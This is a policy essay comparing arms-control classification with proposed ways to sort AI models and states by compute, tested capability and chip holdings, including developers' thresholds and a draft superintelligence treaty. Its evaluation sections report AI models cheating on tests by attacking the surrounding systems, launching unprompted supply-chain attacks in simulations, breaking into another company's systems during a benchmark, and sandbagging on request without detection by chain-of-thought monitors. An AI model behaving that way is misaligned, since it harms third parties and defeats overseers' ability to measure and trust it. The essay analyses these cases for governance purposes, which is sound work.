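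None of the laws counts the compute used to run a model, unless the developer turns the outputs into training data. Many recent models do better on difficult problems if they work through more intermediate steps before answering, and a user can also run a model a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, and one below the threshold may outperform one above it if its user runs it with more compute. A threshold for the compute used to run models would be hard to write because it would apply to customers as well as developers, and the amount changes with every question. A state or company can also gain ability with little compute of its own by downloading a model with published parameters or by distilling someone else's model.

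The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. Developers can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also spares most companies further assessment, whereas the alternative is to evaluate every model on the market. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must file a notification and be tested. They are much weaker reasons to let compute alone decide which models are safe, which a state law without a designation route comes close to doing.

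Compute thresholds are also hard to verify. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026, which the public can use but not download, have not published their training compute, and the laws do not require them to. EU notifications give the figure to the Commission, to two significant digits, but not to the public. The American model reports cover such things as languages and intended uses rather than compute. Outsiders have to estimate compute from reported numbers of chips, training time and cost, and an error of a few tens of per cent in each can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will at least show which companies accept that they are covered.

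California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider how early developers can know that they are covered and whether anyone else can verify this. A compute threshold lets developers know early, but it is hard for others to verify. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold will require another act. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

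## Tested ability as the AI counterpart of range or yield

Training compute lets a regulator sort AI models before anyone has tested them. The leading developers also sort finished models by what they can do, much as treaties classified missiles by how far they had flown. The companies set the capability thresholds themselves, run most of the tests and judge the results. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test some models and publish findings, but they do not assign models to classes.

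### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and a model at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

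Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The CB-1 wording below follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy. The CB-2 wording follows *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
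|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws |
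| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
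| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish |

The two companies set roughly the same lower threshold for weapons but different upper ones. A model that helps an expert design a new pathogen could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold while falling short of CB-2, which requires the model to replace the best experts. An agreement that used both companies' results would have to choose one wording for the upper threshold.

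These thresholds are all written in words, so someone has to judge whether test scores meet them. At OpenAI, automated tests have pass marks that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic also judges its own models. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has been able to ask for external review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

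### Astra and the Critical level

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

The main evidence came from supervised tests on real software. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's experts watched for safety but could not give the model ideas or direct its research.

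This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement against its own commercial interest, which makes it more credible. But in the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and in August it was already rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

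Outsiders could confirm some of this. The makers of the affected software can check that the flaws Astra found are real, though not that it found them unaided. OpenAI also had the security company Irregular test the model. UK AISI ran a pre-release version in simulated networks, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs.

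The UK result supports the claim that Astra can carry out a long attack by itself, but simulated projects cannot show how it would fare against well-defended real ones. The result also seems to conflict with one of OpenAI's own tests, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol cheated in 56 per cent of those tests and Astra in none, which reverses the UK ranking of the two models. Both results can be right, because the tests differed in setting and in what counted as a violation.

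### CB-1 without CB-2

Anthropic has placed Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but according to gentic.news it still added protections against both kinds of weapon.

Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold two weeks before the June decision. According to ConductAtlas' paraphrase, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording concerns replacing world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, but Anthropic's policy page describes it as a revision that makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic wrote in the June system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which seems easier to reconcile with "not crossed" under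 the new wording than under the old. Anthropic may well have had good reasons for the change, but no other party had to agree to it, whereas a missile exporter that wanted to redefine Category I for everyone would need the consent of 34 other governments.

The evidence for CB-2 is also indirect, because nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build a new biological weapon. gentic.news argues that such gaps bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, since missing evidence counts as a negative result. Intermediate warning levels would reduce the bias. Anthropic partly corrected for it in 2025 by applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective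 than we would like".

OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology have a similar problem. In these tests, a model has to predict unpublished laboratory results, such as how mutations affect a protein. OpenAI set the pass marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on one test with a pass mark of 0.60, and 0.45 on another with a pass mark of 0.75. The IAEA's significant quantities also came from an expert panel, but physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs. There is no comparable theory for inferring the ability to design a pathogen from a score on protein prediction.

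### Errors larger than a factor of two

American seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet nuclear test to within a factor of two, so the top of their range was four times the bottom. Errors in AI evaluation can be much larger. METR, an independent research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a range of about 24 times, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. If a treaty set the threshold at 40 hours, a working week, Sol could fall on either side of it, depending on the scoring rule.

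More testing would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a success. If a model finds the answer key instead of doing the task, counting the run as a success exaggerates its skill at that task, but counting it as a failure can hide a different skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Their test scores would give little information about the break-in, the most dangerous thing they did.

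Sampling error adds to this. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, and Sol broke into one. If the targets are treated as a random sample of similar software, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their success rates are roughly 27 to 65 per cent for Astra and 1 to 22 per cent for Sol. The test is therefore large enough to show that Astra is better, but too small to establish whether a model is just above or just below a 50 per cent threshold.

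Faulty tests add further errors. Some versions of Astra worked out from a label in the test software that only one of five proteins was the right answer. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Astra failed to exploit one flaw, then recalled a different one from its training data and exploited that instead. It scored 100 per cent, which OpenAI thinks may be inflated. OpenAI then built a version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on it, so recall does not explain most of its lead.

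### Effort as the counterpart of payload

A model's score depends on the tools, time and number of attempts it gets, much as a missile's range depends on its payload. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when it ran in OpenAI-designed software with memory features. Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent with the neutral software that the test's organisers use for comparisons. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score.

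The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success in one attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model will keep failing a task that is beyond its ability. Still, an attacker needs only one working exploit and can see at once whether it works. ExploitBench therefore gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control. In another test, of working out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI gave each model four attempts. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems and Sol 68.7 per cent, and Astra used about a quarter as much output text as Sol.

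Developers try to measure the most a model could do. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, just as the MTCR annex defines a missile's range with full tanks and the trajectory that takes it farthest. This is hard to do consistently. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its past evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

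The rocket equation gives an upper limit for a missile's range with a given payload, but no equation gives the most that a set of model parameters can do. OpenAI therefore treats every test result as a lower bound. Better supporting software may later raise the ability of a model that is already in use, without new training.

### No kilometres, and scales that run out

Range and yield each have a unit, so two governments can dispute a measurement while agreeing on what they are measuring. AI ability has no such unit, and which model ranks higher can depend on the test.

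| Test | Who ran it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into 22 pieces of software | OpenAI | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | OpenAI | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Reproducing published biological AI models | SecureBio | 83% | 69% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| WCB, another biology test | SecureBio | 61.6% | 67.6% |

In results from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, Astra is better than Sol at biological work with computers but no better, or slightly worse, on some tests of knowledge. Averaging the scores would hide this difference and require a weight for each test. The IAEA's governments had the same difficulty when they tried to measure which states were "most advanced" in atomic energy.

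Unlike missile tests, AI tests can saturate, meaning that models score so close to 100 per cent that the test can no longer separate them. OpenAI's models went from 27 per cent on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal hacking exercises as saturated, along with another test it had used for the High level. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench at the lowest effort setting. If a missile flew past the end of a test range, engineers could measure the next flight over the ocean, but a replacement AI test has different questions, so its scores are not on the same scale as the old ones.

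Scores can also rise quickly between tests. The jump from 27 to 76 per cent took three months, but in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A regulator would need a warning level well below the threshold, like the 50-kiloton trigger for on-site measurements under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Anthropic once tried to leave such a margin, measured in training compute, but found that it could not confidently predict how much ability the extra compute would add.

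### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a missile, an AI model may perform differently when it is being measured, because test questions often differ from ordinary requests in ways the model can detect. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness, and they call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being detected by systems that monitor its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. This shows only that Astra can sandbag on request. In its other alignment tests, OpenAI found no sign that Astra was generally more inclined to break rules than Sol.

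OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card at length, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also scored slightly lower on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others, and two experts found the model weak at thinking up threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators also used different tests, and GPT-6 Astra's results had already varied by test without anyone suspecting sandbagging.

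Governments hid how their missiles performed, and arms control treaties responded by restricting encryption and counting a missile's longest flight as its range. Similar rules could work for a developer that conceals test results. They are less useful if a model holds back in every test, because no result then shows its full ability. OpenAI's framework proposes either finding a way to draw out that ability or assuming a cautious upper value for it. There is no agreed method for calculating that value.

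### A type rule for models

A type rule for AI, modelled on the one in SALT II, would treat every model in a family or compute class as having the highest ability that any of them had shown.

OpenAI already applies a family rule, but uses it to extend lenient classifications. If a model did not cross the High threshold, versions that OpenAI makes from it by fine-tuning, distillation or compression ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to think that their ability has risen significantly. The treaty rule instead extended strict classifications to the whole type, and a lenient classification did not hold for a missile that later flew with more warheads.

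The strict version makes most sense where models share parameters. According to NeuronFeed, GPT-5.5 Pro runs on the same parameters as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation to answer. Classifying them separately would be like putting one missile in two categories depending on how much fuel it carried. Fine-tuned versions are similar, because further training may restore an ability much faster than a new model could be built. Military planners worried about empty warhead places on a missile for the same reason, since warheads could be added back quickly.

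A type rule would also save a lot of testing. OpenAI's *Safety* lists safety documents published between 3 September and 17 November 2026 for at least eight new or updated models in the GPT-6 series, some as additions to Astra's card. An outside institute could hardly test each one thoroughly. With a type rule, it could concentrate on the strongest model and spend more effort drawing out what that model can do. If a model underperformed in its own tests, that would not lower its classification if a close relative had already shown the ability.

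The burden of giving a whole model family one tier depends on how much its members differ. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Counting Sol at High would have changed little, because the 2025 framework requires only strict security at that level, and Sol already needed it for its abilities in biology. Wrongly extending the Critical cyber class would be a heavier burden, because a small, cheap model that cannot break into anything would come under the same safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes how the safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

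A type rule could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. START's counting rule gave missile designers a reason not to test extra warheads, which did little harm because a military was unlikely to rely on what it had never tested. AI evaluation relies on a similar assumption, that attackers will not get more out of a model than its testers did. That assumption is weaker, since attackers can try thousands of approaches with little effort after release. A dangerous ability that a developer avoided testing for would still be in the model, and the public would learn about it later. A type rule would therefore need compulsory tests, run by someone with no stake in the result.

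Compute classes are a poor basis for the rule. If every model above 10^25 FLOP were assigned the highest ability shown by any of them, Astra's designation would have moved other companies' models to the Critical level, including old ones that cannot exploit a simple flaw. Efficient new models just below that threshold would escape the rule. Product names are also a poor basis, because a company could avoid the rule by renaming its next version.

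A more promising rule is to classify models by descent, so that a model inherits the strictest class of any model whose parameters it started from. A developer could get it reclassified by showing an independent tester that the ability was missing. SALT II had a similar rule for aircraft, which could leave a strict class only after changes that the other side could see. An inspector with access to both models could probably recognise a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly. Distillation is harder to trace because the smaller model has new parameters, and only the developer's records of its training data would show which model it had learned from.

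## Sorting states into tiers in an AI treaty

Compute thresholds and capability tests classify AI models, and revenue tests classify the companies that make them. A treaty binds states, and a state may be home to many developers or none. Drafters who want different duties for different states need a criterion for sorting states, such as an action a state took before a certain date, its technical rank or the number of chips it holds. Alternatively, a treaty could apply the same limits on models and chips in every state.

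### The American chip rule of January 2025

The United States has tried sorting countries for AI, though not by treaty. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control office issued a rule that revised its controls on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule put countries into three groups:

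- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions.
- About 120 countries could import chips up to a cap.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could import none.

For most countries in the capped group, the limit up to 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, that many chips could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, in about two months. The cap would have limited how many large models a country could train and how many users it could serve, but it would not have stopped a country from training one model at that threshold.

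The bureau chose the top group by naming the allies it trusted, so a country could not enter by meeting a published number. Poland, a member of both the European Union and NATO, was in the capped group, while Ireland, which is not in NATO, was exempt. A company that met security requirements, however, could apply for special status as a "validated end user", which let it import more.

Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out on 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline. The Trump administration objected that the rule would burden companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

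Italy had used almost the same words about the NPT in the 1960s, but this time the complaint came from the government that had drawn up the tiers. The countries in the capped group had not negotiated their position and got nothing in return for it, whereas non-nuclear-weapon states received promises on disarmament and civil nuclear energy. The tiers lasted four months on paper, which was too short to show whether capped countries would have accepted them or bought chips elsewhere.

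In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating Trump officials. This was partly right, since the announcement that ended the tiers also tightened other chip controls, with warnings about Chinese chips and the use of American chips to train Chinese models.

### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

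The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its Technical Governance Team has written a model treaty to prevent this (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it, and they call the numbers in it their best guesses.

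| What the draft limits | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| A training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| A cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

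The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute of strong models from mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but think nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

A technical body proposes changes to these values, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that fundamental changes need an amendment approved by consensus of the Council, and that a review conference takes place every three years. A state must give twelve months' notice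 to withdraw, compared with three under the NPT. During the notice period, the other parties may act to ensure that the withdrawing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The training limits are the same for every party, so the draft formally has no equivalent of the nuclear-weapon states, but control of the system is unequal. A run above 10^22 FLOP in Brazil would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and the technical body passes everything it learns to those two governments. Scher and colleagues liken the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and can outvote any of them, as it did when it replaced South Africa.

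The rule on challenge inspections further separates the United States and China from other parties. Scher and colleagues model it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. In the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the Council agrees by consensus, so only the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own country. The two governments would still monitor each other through their intelligence services, which the draft protects from interference.

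States outside the agreement form a further class. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A state can leave this class by joining the agreement, and denying it chips is meant partly to give it a reason to join.

### A class closed at a date

An AI treaty that sorted states by a cutoff date, as the NPT does with 1967, would need to tie that date to an event outsiders can see. The public release of an advanced model is the closest equivalent to a nuclear explosion, because anyone can try the model, whereas training happens inside a building that may be used for other work.

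Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders, and that the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up. A tier for states whose developers had released a model within a year of the frontier would therefore have contained only the United States and China. A three-year limit would probably have added France, where the developer Mistral is based, and perhaps others.

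Private ownership makes it unclear which state a qualifying event belongs to. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American. Britain would be in the top tier if the treaty went by the developer's location, but not if it went by ownership. Negotiators in the 1960s never faced this question because governments owned every nuclear bomb. A company can also move or be sold after the cutoff date, and its former home state would keep a status based on a company it no longer has.

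A future cutoff date would start a race to qualify, as it would have done for nuclear tests, but the race would be shorter. Since 100,000 chips can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, even a few months' notice would be enough for a state that already had the chips. A state might also cheat, because a developer could fine-tune another company's published model and present it as its own, whereas nobody can convincingly fake a nuclear explosion. If the class carried duties and no privileges, states would instead want to stay out, and their developers might keep new models private until after the cutoff.

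With a closed class, the negotiators would decide which states belonged, and a state could change class only by amendment. The parties would have nothing to measure later, but the class would exclude a state that took the lead afterwards. This risk is greater in AI than in nuclear weapons because an AI developer can catch up in months or years.

MIRI's draft would create a grandfathered class of models, because its limits apply to new training and companies could keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Once the agreement took effect, nobody could train another model that large without special permission, so the companies that owned the strongest older models would keep an advantage that newcomers could not match. Developers would therefore have an incentive to finish their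 largest runs before that date. Drafters could remove the incentive by backdating the limit to the start of negotiations, but companies would then have to give up models that were legal when they trained them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations, would let others catch up. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. This would remove the resentment a closed class causes, but inspectors would have many more companies to watch.

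### A list of advanced states, reviewed at intervals

The IAEA reserves seats on its Board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the nuclear test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states with reactors ratify it. An AI treaty could draw up a similar list and review it every few years. Listed states might have to admit inspectors and report large training runs, and in return might get a vote on thresholds.

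Computing capacity is the obvious measure. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5, which leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. If a treaty listed every state with more than 1 per cent, it would include the United States, China, and at most about four EU members and four other countries. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would include only the United States and China.

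A ranking by computing capacity depends on whether the drafters count data centres by location or by owner. Many countries have data centres that belong to American companies, and counting by location would move that capacity from the United States to the host. A ranking by capacity also leaves out states that matter for other reasons. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Netherlands would rank low on chips in use, even though it is near the top in its ability to stop others from making them. Scher and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the Council.

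Taiwan is a special difficulty because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear practice, where Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

If a treaty lists states by their share of the world's chips, a state that kept the same number while others built more would eventually drop off the list, although its chips could still train the same models. A threshold set at a fixed number of chips avoids this, but the list then grows as chips become cheaper. Even with yearly reviews of the list, a state with enough chips could train several large models between reviews. In MIRI's draft, parties update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days, and drafters could use the same data to review the list.

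What a state gains by rushing into a tier or hiding its capacity depends on the rights and duties attached to that tier. If the main benefit is a vote, governments will build data centres, or invite foreign companies to build them, to qualify. If the main consequence is inspection, companies will rent capacity abroad to avoid it. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power use, but hiding who uses it is much easier.

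The listed states would probably also decide who is on the list, as they do on the IAEA's Board, and would have little reason to admit rivals. If a universal body decided instead, the states with the most AI capacity might not join. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union called for human control of AI, testing before release and common safety standards. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes that the United States, China and India did not sign. Other governments could agree on a list without the United States and China, the two largest holders, but it would cover only about a tenth of the world's AI capacity.

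### Exemption below a quantity

A treaty could also follow the IAEA's small quantities protocols, which exempt states with little nuclear material from most inspections until they cross a limit. For AI, the natural quantity to measure is the number of chips in a country. The limit should depend on how long an exempt state would need to complete a prohibited training run.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second with low-precision numbers, two and a half times the rate used above for the American cap. The table applies their figure to four cluster sizes and adds their judgement of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

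| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

If a treaty exempts only states that would need at least a year to reach its training threshold, an exempt state could have up to about 3,200 chips with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or about 32 with a threshold of 10^24. The first limit would probably exempt most of the world's smaller states. The second would exempt very few, because a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory already has about 16 chips. A treaty that limits models strictly can therefore exempt few states.

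The American rule of 2025 had a similar exemption for buyers. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a week, so the exemption suited a rule concerned with much larger models.

A state that crossed the limit would leave the exempt class automatically, without a vote. The state would report its own holdings, and chip makers' sales records would provide a check, much as exporters' reports do for nuclear material. This check works better for chips than for uranium in one respect, because a state cannot mine chips. But it depends on counting the chips already in circulation, and on smugglers not supplying more. A state would have to give up chips to return to the exempt class. Under MIRI's draft, broken or surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their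 destruction.

A government that wanted to avoid inspection would stay just under the limit or split its chips among owners. It could also keep few chips at home and train its model through a cloud provider in another country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the American rule addressed this by making providers ask whether a foreign customer meant to export the finished model. A national chip limit would need a similar rule so that rented capacity counted toward the totals of both the customer's state and the host's. The treaty could base inspections on a state's largest training run instead of its chip total, but inspectors would then have to measure the run after it had ended.

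### Tiers for models and chips only

An AI treaty without tiers of states would classify each training run or chip cluster and apply the same duties to everything in a class, wherever it is. Of the agreements examined so far, the Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to this, since a phosgene plant is subject to the same rules in every member state.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that combines principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes ways to prevent training above a critical amount of compute, either by restricting access to chips through licensing and export controls or by building limits into the hardware.

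Others would allow the largest runs, but only in a shared institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares three such plans. One would move development above 10^23 FLOP to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and another would move development above 10^24 FLOP to a multinational consortium. The third proposes an international laboratory for models beyond a "tolerable" level of risk, which it does not express in FLOP. Under these plans, no state could train the most powerful models alone, so states would not compete for that privilege. They would instead argue about who staffed the institution and who could use its models.

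A uniform rule affects states differently. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would stop work in the United States and China but change nothing today in a country with a few hundred chips. Later, it would stop that country from catching up. How governments weigh this depends partly on which risks worry them. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, discusses why governments in the Global South see AI's risks differently from the few countries that lead its development. A government that worries mainly about being left behind may think a uniform ban has the same effect as a top tier it cannot join.

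A state that has no class can't gain by rushing to change it, but it can still gain by hiding a prohibited training run or dividing one among several countries. MIRI's draft addresses divided runs by making each party responsible for what happens in its own jurisdiction. If a company in one country hires an engineer in another who operates chips in a third, all three governments must stop the work. They don't have to decide which state the model belongs to, which is an advantage when companies own the technology.

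Somebody must still set the thresholds, approve exceptions and order inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 41-member council and a conference of all members do this. MIRI's draft gives these powers to two governments, which brings back the tiers of states that its training limits had avoided.

### How well the arms control models fit

Supporters of AI treaties cite precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson and Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Scher and colleagues list a precedent for almost every article of their draft treaty, including the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the 1922 naval treaty, which made countries scrap existing ships. They caution that a precedent shows that a measure can be put into practice, not that it will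 work.

Opponents of AI arms control doubt that states will give up something so useful. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why governments are investing so heavily. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. By this reasoning, the ban on chemical weapons is weak evidence that states would restrict AI, since armies that gave up nerve gas still had explosives.

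Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. The second claim matters more, because restraint is rational for one government only if it can tell whether the other is also holding back.

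The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Lamberth and Scharre (2023) draw on, describe a trade-off in monitoring, because the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to a rival. This problem is worse for AI than it was for missile counting. An inspector who counts warheads does not learn how to build them, but under MIRI's draft the technical body's staff see all the training code and data for a monitored run, and information about the run goes to the US and Chinese governments. A Japanese developer, for example, would be showing its methods to the governments of its largest competitors.

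Private ownership is another difference between AI and earlier arms control. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model, since national laws already bind private factories to its rules. But a ban on larger models would stop AI companies' main work, whereas chemical companies were not in the business of making nerve gas. Scher and colleagues expect that the American government might have to take over some chips and compensate the owners.

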